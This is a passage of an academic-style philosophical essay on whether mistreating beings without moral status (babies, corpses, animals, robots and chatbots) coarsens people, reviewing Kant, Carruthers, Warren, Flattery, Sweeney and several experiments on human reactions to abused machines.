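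The coarsening argument can also justify protecting babies and severely confused adults for the sake of everyone else. Carruthers uses it to support his view that self-interested agents would give rights to every human being. He argues that the cries of a baby, or of a confused old woman dying of cancer, differ only slightly from those of an ordinary child or adult, so a person who can ignore them can probably ignore anyone's. If the agents agreed on a rule that left these people out, the rule would clash with natural sympathy and might gradually erode it, leaving nobody safe. He sees no such danger in leaving out animals, because the difference between them and us is obvious.

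This argument gives a baby much more protection than a dog, including protection against painless killing. But it relies on the claim that people cannot safely draw lines among beings with human form. The white racists in Carruthers's own comparison seem to draw such a line without treating other whites any worse. If that is possible, a society might be able to exclude a small group of babies from protection without making anyone else less safe.

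Warren gives an example of a society that seems to have tolerated infanticide without becoming cruel to children. Among the Arapesh of Papua New Guinea, as the anthropologist Margaret Mead described them, a father who heard the sex of his newborn child would call out either "Wash it" or "Do not wash it". If he said not to, the midwives left the baby to die. The victims were girls in families that already had several. Yet Mead found the Arapesh gentle, and very kind to their children. Warren concludes that the case against infanticide shouldn't depend on the claim that tolerating it erodes other moral rules. But the Arapesh are only one society, and they made their decision at birth, before anyone had looked after the child, so their example doesn't show that people could safely become used to hurting babies.

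### Protecting babies for the sake of adults

Some philosophers accept that babies have no right to life of their own. Tooley argues in *Abortion and Infanticide* that neither foetuses nor infants meet the condition for having one, which Warren explains is the ability to want to go on existing. Jeffrey Reiman likewise writes that nothing about infants themselves makes killing them wrong, in a passage that the Christian Research Institute's *Death with a Happy Face* quotes disapprovingly. The legal philosopher John Finnis, who debated Reiman in 2000, reports in Public Discourse that Reiman thinks children acquire rights only after several years, when they begin to care consciously about staying alive. Finnis objects that a law against infanticide would then rest only on "the feelings and dispositions of adults".

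A law against infanticide couldn't rest on fear, which is one ordinary reason for punishing murder. *Discussing infanticide* (2013) cites Jeremy Bentham's remark that infanticide need not alarm even the most timid person, because everyone who hears of it is too old to be a victim. Someone who thinks babies have no claims must therefore justify the law by adults' attachment to babies, or by what killing them would do to adults.

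Warren bases her case for protecting newborns mostly on other people's attachment to them. She thinks a newborn has no more natural claim to life than a foetus just before birth, but that we should treat it "as if" it had one, because it has entered the social world and other people have begun to know and care for it. Because of adoption, parents who can't raise a baby also seldom have to keep it. She accepts that this protection depends on circumstances. Where women face savage punishment for an illegitimate birth, and have no access to abortion or adoption, she thinks infanticide may be the least tragic choice.

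Many people who could accept an as-if right for dogs find one for babies appalling. An example in McMahan's *Infanticide* helps to explain why. A woman dies in childbirth and leaves a healthy premature baby with no living relatives or family friends. Four three-year-olds in the same hospital will die within a day unless they receive transplants, and the baby's organs would save all four. A reviewer suggested that the doctors might hesitate out of obligation to the dead mother. McMahan answers that if killing the baby is wrong, it is wrong "because of the infant's own nature and moral status", not because it would disrespect the parents.

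The same answer applies to the coarsening argument. Suppose the surgeons could take a pill that would leave them as gentle after the operation as before. On the causal version, the pill would remove the objection to killing the baby, at least if nobody else found out, but hardly anyone would agree that it did. A defender of the expressive version could say that surgeons willing to take the pill would show terrible callousness, but would have to explain what they were being callous about.

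Rodger, Blackshaw and Miller (2018) argue in *Beyond Infanticide* that theories which base the right to life on acquired mental abilities can justify harming infants in other ways besides killing them. Someone who grants infants a claim not to suffer can resist part of this argument, but a claim based on suffering would also cover animals.

Finnis thinks it is a mistake to treat moral status as something adults can grant. A person with rights, he says, "matters whether we like it or not". In his view, even an embryo has the same status as an adult, because it already has the basic capacity to develop reason. He imagines having a brain tumour that doctors can cure only by removing all his memories and languages. He would then be unconscious for nine months before he could start learning again. He would be mentally much like a newborn, but he insists that he would still be the same person.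 A philosopher who disagreed about newborns could reply that Finnis would keep his rights because he had already led a life, whereas a newborn has not.

McMahan (2013) argues that any consistent set of beliefs about abortion, infanticide and killing animals will include something counterintuitive. If so, the fact that as-if rights for babies sound wrong isn't a decisive objection to them. But babies still create a difficulty for anyone who uses the coarsening argument about dogs. Saying that babies have only as-if rights means denying that they matter for their own sake, which most people are surer of than they are of any theory about reason. Saying that babies do matter for their own sake means admitting that a being can matter without being able to reason, and finding another explanation of why dogs don't.

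### Corpses and foetuses

A corpse is a better candidate for an as-if right than a baby, because it feels nothing and has no future. Carruthers's idea that a corpse is an image of the dead person explains why mistreating it might still matter. *Dead Bodies as Quasi Persons* (2024), a law review article, describes how US law protects the dignity of the dead from visual, physical and sexual abuse through criminal statutes, tort law, licensing and zoning rules.

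The article's main test case is unclaimed bodies, which are also a useful test of the coarsening argument. When no family comes forward, there may be nobody to take offence, but treating the body as rubbish still seems wrong. One plausible reason is that people who did this would be practising contempt for something that looks just like a person. They might also be showing contempt they already felt for the living. The article criticises the mistreatment of some dead bodies, especially those of Black people, and this mistreatment is probably related to how others treated those people when they were alive.

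Protecting the image of a person makes sense only while it doesn't burden actual people too much. Candy could throw her grandfather's remains out of the window because she had to go on living in the cabin. If respect for the human form led a country to forbid surgeons to open corpses, and patients died for lack of transplants, the ban would sacrifice people to honour what resembles them. The danger to surgeons' characters wouldn't justify the ban either, unless removing a kidney to save a life made them callous, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

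Foetuses are harder, because the argument from human form applies to some and not to others. Carruthers thinks the agents could safely leave out early foetuses because they don't look or behave much like us. That reason no longer holds by late pregnancy. McMahan notes that a foetus can survive outside the womb from about five months, while some births come after nine, so for about four months a foetus and a newborn can be the same age. If a premature baby's appearance gives it an as-if right, a foetus of the same age should have one too, or at least something close to it. A defender could reply that nobody hears a foetus cry, though doctors can now watch it move on a screen.

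Protecting a foetus can burden someone else much more, however, because it is inside a woman's body. Warren argues that the law cannot treat foetuses as persons without treating women as less than persons. In 1987, a hospital in Washington obtained a court order for a Caesarean section on Angie Carder, who was dying of cancer. Carder, her family and her doctors opposed the operation. The doctors thought that the foetus was too undeveloped to live and that Carder was probably too weak to survive surgery. She and the baby died soon afterwards.

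Warren also describes a case in San Diego in which prosecutors charged a woman with child neglect after her son was born with brain damage, partly because she had allegedly had sex with her husband against medical advice. The case failed, but a bill in New South Wales would have let prosecutors charge women who smoked or ate badly during pregnancy. Warren objects that such measures violate women's rights, which is reason enough to oppose them. Those who worry about the coarsening of people's character have a further reason, since judges and doctors who get used to overriding pregnant women's refusals may find it easier to override those of other patients.

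## Extending the argument to robots and chatbots

A corpse can have an as-if right because it looks like a person, even though it feels nothing. A robot may also feel nothing, but it can move, plead and pull away when somebody hits it. If people become callous by getting used to signs of pain, mistreating a machine that imitates those signs well might make them more callous than mistreating a corpse would.

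### From Kant's dog to the robot pet

Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, asks whether robots that people grow fond of should get limited legal protection, modelled on laws against animal abuse. Social robots are built to interact with people, such as PARO, a robotic baby seal that keeps people with dementia company. In the 2016 version, Darling borrows Kant's argument that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane, and says that this "logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions".

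The argument extends to robots only if they affect people's habits as animals do, and Darling's evidence for this is indirect. According to Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, she points to laws in many US states that recognise a link between abusing animals and abusing children. But animal abuse can be a useful warning sign without making anyone more violent, and these laws do not cover machines. Darling is more cautious in remarks reported on MIT's alumni website, where she says that "we don't know the answer", but that getting used to cruelty towards lifelike robots might make people crueller.

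Susan Leigh Anderson also draws on Kant in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011), a chapter about the rules that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots. In a passage that Flattery quotes, she says that people must treat even beings without moral standing respectfully "if there is any chance" that failing to do so would lead people to treat each other worse. This condition is so easily met that, taken literally, it would protect printers, since there is some chance that swearing at a printer makes a man more impatient with his children.

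Flattery's three steps also apply if animals are replaced with "sentient-like robots", which look and behave as if they were sentient, whether or not they are. Only the first step, that treating these robots badly makes people more likely to treat human beings badly, needs a new defence. If a robot dog's yelp arouses the same reluctance to cause pain as a real dog's, repeatedly kicking the robot could wear that reluctance down. Flattery admits that he knows of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat other people badly.

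Mark Coeckelbergh, one of the philosophers who complained that protecting robots for our own sake gives the wrong kind of reason, has also looked for reasons of exactly that kind. In 2021 he asked whether people should treat a robot pet like Kant's dog. He gave four reasons for protecting a robot without claiming to know anything about its inner life, and he thinks any one of them is enough:

- Other people would regard someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as a danger to human beings.
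- Somebody is attached to the robot.
- Somebody plays or works with the robot, and the shared activity is worth continuing.
- People seriously doubt whether the robot has moral status.

Only the first of these is a coarsening argument, and it makes the robot's protection depend partly on public opinion. If everyone in a town laughed at people kicking robots, nobody would think worse of the kicker, though he might still be hardening himself. Attachment protects a robot only while someone is fond of it. Regan objected to basing duties regarding animals on affection for the same reason. The appeal to shared activity would protect a blind man's cane as well as his guide dog. Coeckelbergh counts the appeal to doubt as indirect because the doubt is in the human being. But a woman who spares a robot because it might suffer does so for its own sake, as did the cook who was unsure about the crab.

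### Robots that do not suffer

The most common objection is that animals suffer and robots do not. David Levy, who writes about robots and artificial intelligence, raised it in 2009 and concluded that animal rights are not a sound model for robot rights. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, think the comparison misleads people about the moral status of humanoid robots, about legal liability, and about how treating robots a certain way affects how people treat each other. They accept that there are real similarities, and a summary from the University of Bergen mentions that people become attached to both robots and animals, can train both, and can be helped or harmed by both.

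The choice of animals also makes the comparison seem more convincing. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) observes that writers usually compare robots with pets and working animals, such as a sheepdog that is both a companion and a helper. But people slaughter other animals and experiment on them, and someone who compared robots with broiler chickens or laboratory rats might conclude that robots deserve very little.

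Flattery replies that in Kant's argument a dog's pain matters only because of how people respond to it, so a convincing imitation of pain could have the same effect. This is a good reply on behalf of the causal version, because the argument aims to protect people. Levy would be right if the aim were to protect robots for their own sake.

The objection is stronger against the expressive version. Carruthers condemns Astrid's game of darts because it shows indifference to suffering, but a man who kicks a machine that he knows feels nothing shows no such indifference. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video in which an employee kicked its robot dog, Spot, which scrambled to stay upright. The video was meant to demonstrate the robot's agility, so the kick isn't evidence of a fault in the employee, though many viewers were uncomfortable or angry. Someone who kicked a robot dog at home because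 he liked to see it scramble would be easier to criticize. He might be enjoying the thought of an animal in distress, and that would be a fault even if no animal was there.

The duty-to-self version can also count against being tender to robots. In *The march of the robot dogs*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that being sentimental about robot pets breaches a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately, and that it is unethical to design robots that encourage the delusion. If he and Kant are both right, the owner of a robot dog has a duty to himself both to preserve his sympathy and to avoid fooling himself about what he is sympathizing with. A healthy adult can do both by leaving the robot unharmed and remembering that it isn't grateful. This is harder for a patient with dementia, who may get comfort from PARO partly because she takes it for a living animal.

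Levy wants people to treat robots well because of the example they set, even though he rejects the comparison with animals. In a passage that Sweeney quotes, he says that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it may come to think it is acceptable to treat people that way. This is also a kind of spillover, but it occurs in the onlooker, and the parent might be as gentle with people as ever.

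Sweeney answers that children also see their parents hit a laptop when it crashes, and they don't conclude that it is all right to hit people. To draw that conclusion from seeing someone hit a robot, a child would have to put robots and people in the same category. This is a fair point about laptops, but a four-year-old might well group a talking humanoid with people, especially if it has a face and a name and asks how her day was. So Levy's argument is strongest for the most lifelike machines and the youngest children.

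### Knowing that it is a machine

Sweeney's own objection is that people believe a dog yelps because it is in pain, but explicitly believe that a robot does not. A man who smashes robots may therefore be getting used to smashing things he knows can't feel, and that habit need not affect how he treats anyone who can feel.

She supports this with an account she calls "fictional dualism", on which people experience a social robot as a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it. An owner who feels sorry for a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa is pitying a character he has largely made up. People's feelings about fiction can be intense, but they tend to pass quickly. Someone may leave the cinema in tears and be laughing about it minutes later, and he wouldn't make an important decision out of sympathy for a character in the film.

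Flattery replies that people's moral reactions depend far more on how a being looks and behaves than on what they believe about it. In several experiments, people were reluctant to hit robots or switch them off, though they almost certainly knew that the robots felt nothing. Darling similarly says in MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* that people treat robots as if they were alive "even though we know perfectly well they're machines". Flattery worries that people who keep suppressing these reactions will gradually lose them.

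This shows only that knowing the facts doesn't prevent the first pang of pity. The causal version also requires that suppressing pity for a machine weakens pity for people, and knowing the facts could still affect whether that happens. Someone who has watched a hundred horror films flinches less at the next one but may still feel faint when a friend cuts her hand, perhaps because he has learned to ignore only blood on a screen.

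Unlike someone watching a film, a person who beats a robot does the beating himself. Sweeney accepts that kicking a robot is physically very like kicking a person, but says it still feels different because a robot has no warm skin, sweat or blood. She compares fighting one to fighting a standard lamp, which goes too far, since a lamp doesn't stagger or beg. She also concedes that designers could one day remove the physical differences, but thinks the experience would still be emotionally different because the person would know that nobody was being hurt. That is plausible for someone who smashes one robot at a party, but much less clear for someone who does it every evening for years.

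Sparrow raises another difficulty in a 2017 paper about robots that people might use to act out rape. As Flattery quotes him, raping a robot could make the rape of women more likely only if it represents the rape of a woman. Flattery generalizes this to the principle that abusing a robot spreads to sentient beings only if it represents abusing them. He assumes that the representation is in the abuser's mind, consciously or not. If people can react morally to a robot without having a sentient being in mind, he argues, the principle is false. If a lifelike robot automatically makes them think of one, the principle is harmless to the argument, because abusing such a robot will always represent abusing a sentient being.

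This is the weakest of Flattery's replies. Its first half shows only that people can have a moral reaction without having anyone in mind, but the principle is about what makes people more dangerous. A man could wince as he smashes a robot, think of nobody, and be no more likely to hurt a person afterwards.

The assumption that representation is mental is also doubtful. Sparrow calls the act an "advertisement" for real rape, and an advertisement works through what it conveys to the people who see it. A crowd that burns a politician's effigy is threatening her, even if the man who lights it isn't thinking about her. If Sparrow means public representation of this kind, the dilemma doesn't apply to his argument. Whether an act represents abuse would then depend on custom and setting, as Carruthers thinks disrespect for a corpse does. Destroying a humanoid in a crash test would represent nothing,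 while a club where men met to abuse robot women would express contempt for women, whatever each member had in mind.

### Which machines and which acts

Under this argument, a machine's protection depends on how it looks and behaves, so some machines should get much more protection than others, and some acts should be ruled out while others are permitted. The table gives a rough judgement of how much reason the causal version would provide against three kinds of act if mistreating lifelike machines makes people treat each other somewhat worse.

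| Machine | Insulting it | Beating or tormenting it | Scrapping it quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Almost none | Weak | None |
| Robot dog | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Humanoid | Strong | Very strong | Weak |
| Text chatbot | Strong | Strong, but only for torment in words | None |

Flattery suggests that the argument doesn't cover factory robots or washing machines. A worker who attacks a factory arm with a spanner may be getting into the habit of giving in to his temper, like Regan's child with the crayons. That is a reason for him to stop, but it applies equally to attacking a filing cabinet. The argument applies better to a robot dog that whimpers, because the person who beats it has to ignore the whimpering. Insulting the robot dog matters less, since people call real dogs all sorts of names in a friendly voice.

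Rudeness to humanoid robots may matter more in practice than violence, because few people would beat a machine with a human face but many might bark orders at one all day. If habits carry over, a household that never says "please" to its robot could become less polite to a human cleaner.

Quietly scrapping a machine does little to harden its owner, unless it begs him to stop. But Kant accused the man who shot his old dog of ingratitude, and a robot dog might also have served for years. Flattery mentions soldiers who wanted their own damaged robots repaired rather than replaced. Long service can't be enough to require gratitude, though, or people would have to be grateful to their washing machines. Kant praised the dog for something that resembled loyalty. A robot that greets its owner at the door every evening also seems a little loyal, so there may be something callous about dropping it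 into a skip while the children watch. Still, it would be hard to argue that he must keep it in the house after it has broken down.

Chatbots are a problem for Flattery's version because it relies heavily on robots having bodies. He takes his definition of a robot from a technical standard that requires the machine to act in the physical world, which excludes chatbots. He also relies on bodies when he responds to critics who point out that researchers have not established that violent video games make players commit violence. He answers, among other things, that a robot is physically present in a way that a game character is not, and that this probably affects how people respond to it. This answer doesn't apply to chatbots because they, like game characters, appear only on a screen.

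However, bodies matter most for physical violence. Sweeney quotes Marcus Schulzke, a defender of video games, who says that using a controller is too unlike firing a gun to be practice for it. But typing an insult to a chatbot is almost exactly like typing one to a colleague, so a chatbot may be better practice for cruelty in messages than a robot dog is for cruelty to animals. The three steps don't require a body either. If "machines" replaces "robots", they cover any chatbot that seems to have feelings.

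People interact with a chatbot only through words, so the argument applies only to what they say to it. It gives them a reason not to abuse a chatbot or make it plead for their amusement, but no reason to keep a chat window open, because closing one is not much like anything people do to each other, except perhaps hanging up the phone.

It is also hard to say what counts as treating a chatbot badly. Flattery's test is whether the treatment would be wrong if the being had moral status. If a chatbot had the status of a person, it might be wrong to make it work all night without pay, or to ask it the same question forty times. Yet nobody becomes cruel by asking a chatbot for a recipe at three in the morning. Someone who gets used to an assistant that never tires might become impatient with human assistants who do. But it would be absurd to give chatbots evenings off to prevent this, since he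 could much more simply remember that people need rest.

### Property, bans and public disapproval

Property law would leave an owner free to torment his own robot or invite his friends to do it. It also ignores what a thing looks like, so it treats a robot dog no differently from a lawnmower of the same price. It is no use for chatbots, because even though the user doesn't own the chatbot, his insults don't damage it.

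A law based on the coarsening argument would restrain owners too, and lawmakers could pass it without assuming that robots matter for their own sake. Flattery points out that a community of strict Kantians could have passed today's animal cruelty laws without believing that animals have moral status.

Such a law would be much narrower than some of the honours governments have given machines. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, and Tokyo granted residency to a chatbot. The coarsening argument might support a rule against beating Sophia in public, but it gives no reason to let Sophia vote or own a house, since denying a machine a vote doesn't accustom anyone to cruelty.

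If lawmakers enforced the principle that people should avoid whatever makes them treat others worse, they might have to ban heavy drinking and police work as well. Flattery replies that only very lifelike robots are a serious concern, so the argument about robots doesn't require a ban on drinking. But the principle isn't limited to robots, and it does give people a reason to drink less. His better reply is that nearly every moral principle would forbid too much if lawmakers enforced all of it, and that deciding how much to enforce is a separate and difficult question.

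One would at least have to weigh the danger against the drawbacks of a ban, and Sweeney sees some that are easy to miss. Beating up a robot might let some people release their aggression safely, although she offers this only as a possibility. She also fears that rights for social robots would obstruct their use in places such as dementia care, where a living pet could be dangerous. A narrow ban on tormenting robots needn't have that effect, since nurses can use PARO without tormenting it, but a broader right against being switched off or taken apart for repairs could.

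She adds that societies already permit and celebrate violence in sport. Millions of people, including children, watch boxers beat each other on television. If distress at the sight of violence were enough to justify a ban on hurting robots, it would seem to justify a ban on boxing too. This is a good objection to protecting robots on the grounds that hurting them upsets onlookers. It is weaker against the coarsening argument, because boxers learn to stop at the bell and hit only people who have agreed to it, while someone who torments a robot as it begs him to stop is practising something quite different.

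Sweeney still allows for criticism of how people behave. It isn't illegal to teach a child to destroy her teddies in a series of sacrificial ceremonies, she says, but "neither is it good parenting". In her view, the law is only the most extreme way to discourage bad behaviour. This brings her closer to Flattery, who counts a well-established social norm as a kind of right. They could agree that people should disapprove of tormenting robots, even if they differed on whether to call that disapproval a right. They would still disagree about the psychology, because she thinks the evidence for indirect harm is too weak to justify restricting anyone's freedom.

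### Making machines seem less alive

Unlike the dogs Kant wrote about, robots exist only because companies make them. Flattery would therefore rather have designers make robots seem less sentient than have lawmakers protect the robots afterwards. He calls his principle "Minimize Sentient Appearance".

This is stricter than asking for honesty. The philosopher Margaret Boden and her colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent", so that nobody could use the robot to exploit vulnerable people. A robot dog with a clear panel showing its circuits might satisfy them, but it wouldn't satisfy Flattery if it still whimpered, because he thinks people can react to the whimper even while looking at the circuits.

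The principle doesn't require designers to prevent every attachment. People have treated robot vacuum cleaners as pets, and in the 1970s many people kept pet rocks. Flattery sets these cases aside because the owners chose to pretend, and focuses on machines that set off a reaction whether people want it or not. The principle also allows exceptions where a lifelike robot does enough good, for instance by providing health care or by helping some people improve their characters when nothing else would.

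That last exception could be a large one. Locke praised a mother who gave her daughters animals to look after, because he thought caring for them would teach kindness. If cruelty to a robot can make a child crueller, caring for one might make her kinder, and a robot that showed no feelings would give her nothing to care for. A defender can't reasonably assume that only bad habits carry over. Whether to give a child a robot puppy would then depend on whether she is more likely to treat it kindly or cruelly.

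Applying the principle to chatbots would mean changing how they write. A company could stop its chatbot from saying that it is lonely or that an insult has hurt it. The chatbot could still be polite, since text can be courteous without seeming to come from something with feelings. But some customers pay for companion chatbots because they seem to have feelings, so the companies that sell them would have the most to lose.

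### The case against robot rights

Joanna Bryson goes further and would deny robots any rights. In 2010 she argued that people should treat them as slaves, meaning property to which nobody owes anything. She grants that someone might build a robot that can suffer, and concludes that designers shouldn't build robots to which their owners could have obligations. Her rule for designers differs from Flattery's because she wants to prevent real suffering in machines that people own, while he wants to prevent the appearance of it. His rule would allow a robot that suffered silently but forbid one that screamed convincingly and felt nothing, and hers would do the reverse.

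Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, agree with Bryson that human welfare should come first, but reject the word "slave". They argue that only a being that can be dehumanised can be a slave, so calling a robot a slave already treats it as human. They think a robot is not the kind of thing that could have rights or be denied them. They see machines as parts of human life, as a cane becomes part of how a blind man perceives the street.

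Birhane and van Dijk nevertheless accept something very close to the coarsening argument. They compare the owner of a robot slave with the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale, who believed they were giving another man painful electric shocks. The man was an actor and felt nothing, but some volunteers were badly shaken, and one searched the death notices for fear that he had killed the man. Birhane and van Dijk conclude that nobody wrongs the robot, just as nobody injured the actor, and that the only possible victims are the person who has made himself a slave-owner and perhaps society as a whole, which may have reasons to reject such practices.

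The comparison has an important gap because Milgram's volunteers thought the shocks were real, whereas the owner of a robot knows that it is a machine. The experiment shows how badly people can feel about an act they mistakenly believe is cruel, but not what happens to people who knowingly pretend to be cruel, which is the case Sweeney thinks is harmless.

Birhane and van Dijk also object that the debate distracts from the harm machines already do. They mention biased software, vacuum cleaners that map people's homes, and badly paid workers who label data. They describe Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who reported in 2019 that a delivery robot had trapped her in the road by blocking the ramp to the pavement. They say that asking about the robot's right to be there is like "protecting the gun instead of the victim".

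An as-if right can deal with the pavement case. It exists for people's sake, so it should not be upheld when it would leave a woman stuck in traffic. Pushing a machine out of her way doesn't make her callous. The complaint about distraction is harder to assess. Birhane and van Dijk give plenty of evidence that these systems hurt people, but less evidence that philosophers' discussion of robot rights makes anyone slower to stop the harm. Still, lawmakers have limited time, and the delivery company is a more urgent problem than the feelings of people who see someone kick its robots.

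Some writers fear that giving machines rights would weaken people's rights. Fasel (2025), in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, thinks the fear is justified, mainly because scholars usually base a machine's entitlements on its individual characteristics. He suggests basing any legal rights on the group the machine belongs to, which he calls its "quasi species". An as-if right avoids the danger in another way, because it doesn't depend on the machine's own abilities.

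### Doubts about chatbots and worries about their users

By 2025, the companies that make chatbots had joined the argument. That August, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, urged developers not to build AI that seems conscious. He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but he worried that people would believe they were and campaign for machine rights. The same month, the AI company Anthropic enabled two of its Claude models to end conversations with persistently abusive users. Anthropic said it was very uncertain whether its models had moral status, and presented the change as an easy precaution in case they could be harmed.

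Suleyman's advice resembles Flattery's principle for designers, but they fear opposite mistakes. Flattery fears that people who know a machine feels nothing will ignore its apparent distress and become callous. Suleyman fears that people will take a machine's apparent feelings seriously and care too much about it. A chatbot that never seemed to have feelings would address both concerns.

The stated purpose of Anthropic's precaution is to protect the models themselves, so it is not an as-if right. A company could adopt the same feature for the sake of its users, since they can't practise abuse on a chatbot that has ended the conversation. As with the crab, proof that chatbots feel nothing would remove the precaution's purpose but not the worry about users.

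DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, holds that a robot would have moral status if it were sentient, even if it were not alive. He assumes that a conscious robot is possible, since nobody knows enough about minds to rule it out. But it may be difficult to tell whether a robot is sentient, because the usual evidence about animals is missing. Scientists can compare a crab's nerves with ours and ask how pain might have helped its ancestors, but a robot has no nerves and did not evolve. DeGrazia also warns that making robots more useful might eventually make them sentient, and people would then be exploiting the machines they had built to serve them.

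If that is a real possibility, the two concerns can require opposite designs. To protect users, a company might train its chatbot never to mention distress. To find out whether the chatbot could be in distress, researchers would want it to be able to report any possible sign. Such reports are weak evidence, because chatbots learn to write from people, who often complain. But if a company trained its chatbot not to make them, it would be harder to learn whether the chatbot suffers.

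## Whether mistreating machines changes how people treat people

Research on how people react to machines deals with three questions that are easy to confuse: whether people feel for machines, whether they think badly of those who abuse machines, and whether abusing machines makes people treat each other worse. Suppose a woman sees a man kick a robot dog, feels sorry for it and thinks he is cruel. Her reaction shows that people can pity a machine and think badly of someone who abuses it. It doesn't show that kicking the robot will make him rougher with his children, and the causal version of the coarsening argument depends on that kind of effect.

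By 2023 there was already plenty of evidence that people sympathize with robots, but Flattery wrote that year that he knew of no study showing that mistreating machines changes how people treat each other. Newer experiments come closer to testing that effect, though they are brief and mostly concern chatbots.

### Feeling for machines

In two studies from 2007, Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues tested whether people would strike robots or switch them off. According to Flattery, people resisted more when the robot simulated intelligence and emotion. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, add that people were less willing to switch off a robot that seemed agreeable. Bartneck's team took such resistance as a sign that people partly regard the robots as alive. Flattery thinks this goes too far, because people can hesitate without regarding a robot as even partly alive.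 They may also hesitate to smash a clever robot because it looks expensive, as they would with a good watch. This is a weaker explanation for their reluctance to switch a robot off, since that does no damage.

Darling's workshop with Pleos, robot baby dinosaurs, is an even more popular example, but accounts of how it ended differ. In Flattery's version, groups played with their Pleos for about 45 minutes, were uncomfortable when Darling told them to punish the robots, and unanimously refused to destroy one. Darling, in her talk *Why we have an emotional connection to robots*, agrees that people would not strike their own robots or destroy another team's, but says that one man finally took a hatchet to a dinosaur and a half-serious moment of silence followed. Robohub, a robotics news site, also reports that one Pleo was "killed".

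The workshop still shows that many people dislike hurting a toy that they know feels nothing. But it had no comparison group, and the participants made their choices in front of each other, so reluctance to be seen smashing a toy dinosaur may have influenced them. For the coarsening argument, the most relevant fact would be how the man with the hatchet treated people afterwards.

Other experiments did include a comparison. In 2009 Riek and colleagues found that people who watched videos of someone mistreating robots felt more empathy for the humanlike ones than for the mechanical-looking ones. In 2015 Darling and her colleagues found that people responded with more empathy to small robot bugs when the researchers described them as having emotions.

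People also react to machines that have no body. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study of 22 people who talked to a chatbot called Day. They knew Day was artificial, but some felt guilty after trolling it and relieved when it set boundaries. Even after the researchers revealed the strategies they had programmed into Day, participants kept talking about what it "wanted".

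Guilt of this kind could be evidence against coarsening as easily as for it. Someone who feels bad after trolling a chatbot still has the sympathy that Kant wanted people to keep, and she may be gentler next time. If abuse hardens people, their guilt should fade as they repeat the abuse, so researchers would have to measure guilt more than once to detect the change.

### Judging people who abuse machines

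In their own experiment, Yang and colleagues studied how people judge abuse. They recruited 201 people online and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos, all about 35 seconds long. In one, a person breaks the legs off a six-legged "Spider" robot one at a time. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot so that it keeps falling over. In the third, they hit, shove and taunt a Unitree robot.

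Participants then rated the robot and their own feelings, and wrote about whether the treatment was acceptable. The table gives the average ratings and the moral question that dominated the written answers.

| Robot | How human it seemed | Anger | Guilt | Main moral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | Is it just property, and can it feel? |
| Two-legged | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | What does this say about the abuser? |
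| Unitree | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | Is this like hurting a living thing? |

People who saw the Spider often said that a machine has no feelings, or that destroying property is wasteful. One remarked that property law already protects robots. People who saw the two-legged robot more often condemned the abusers, and one expected that anyone who wanted to mistreat a robot would probably want to mistreat people too. Several people who saw the Unitree robot compared the abuse to torturing an animal, and some warned that it would lead to the abuse of living things.

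Participants' concerns did not shift cleanly from property to character. Some people who saw the Spider also worried that abusing it would train people to depersonalise others. The videos differed in what the abusers did as well as in how the robots looked, and taunting a robot looks more like bullying than breaking its legs does. The paper also inconsistently describes the Unitree robot, first as fully humanoid and elsewhere as four-legged and animal-like, and participants did not rate it as clearly more human than the two-legged robot. So the study shows that people reason differently about a mechanical spider than about more lifelike robots, but it can't show that their reasoning changes steadily as robots become more human.

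Many of these participants evidently believe Flattery's first step, or something close to it. But they were predicting what abusers would do next, and nobody checked their predictions. The study is better evidence for Coeckelbergh's point that other people will regard someone who mistreats a robot as bad or dangerous.

Parents' judgements may matter more, because parents can act on them. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) reports an online experiment on how parents perceive and respond to children's aggression towards robots, smart speakers and tablets. If a parent tells a child off for hitting a robot, the child may learn something about hitting in general. Whether a child who isn't told off goes on to hit people is a separate question.

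### From chatbots to people

One experiment comes close to testing the premise. In July 2025, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges recruited 200 Americans who supervised other people at work (*How Human is AI?*, 2026). Each used ChatGPT to draft a public statement about a dangerous toy and then to get advice on an ethical dilemma. The researchers randomly assigned them to praise ChatGPT's answers, to blame it and say that it should be ashamed, to express anger, or to stay neutral. The participants then had five minutes to write to Jamie, a fictional subordinate who had admitted to forgetting a critical test of a newly released product.

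The researchers analysed 151 of these emails. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion than those from people who had praised it (an average rating of 2.21 against 1.38), more hostility (2.08 against 1.21) and more disappointment. The researchers had hidden an instruction in white type to detect AI-written emails, and they excluded the 19 people it caught.

Random assignment gives this experiment a large advantage over most research on cruelty to animals. The researchers told some participants to blame ChatGPT, so existing callousness is unlikely to explain why those participants wrote harsher emails.

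But for the emails, Bernays and colleagues report differences between blame and praise, not between blame and neutrality. Blaming a chatbot may have made people harsher, or praising one may have made them kinder. Only the first would support the claim that mistreating machines makes people treat each other worse. The two tasks were also very similar. People who had just scolded a machine for poor work had to answer someone who had confessed to poor work, and they may have carried on in the same tone or guessed what the researchers were looking for. And a harsh email to an imaginary colleague a few minutes later does not show a lasting change in character.

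Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, found a smaller effect in two larger experiments with 1,261 people in total. Each participant spent two and a half minutes inventing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, which some participants thought was an AI and others thought was a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption that another person, Taylor, had supposedly written.

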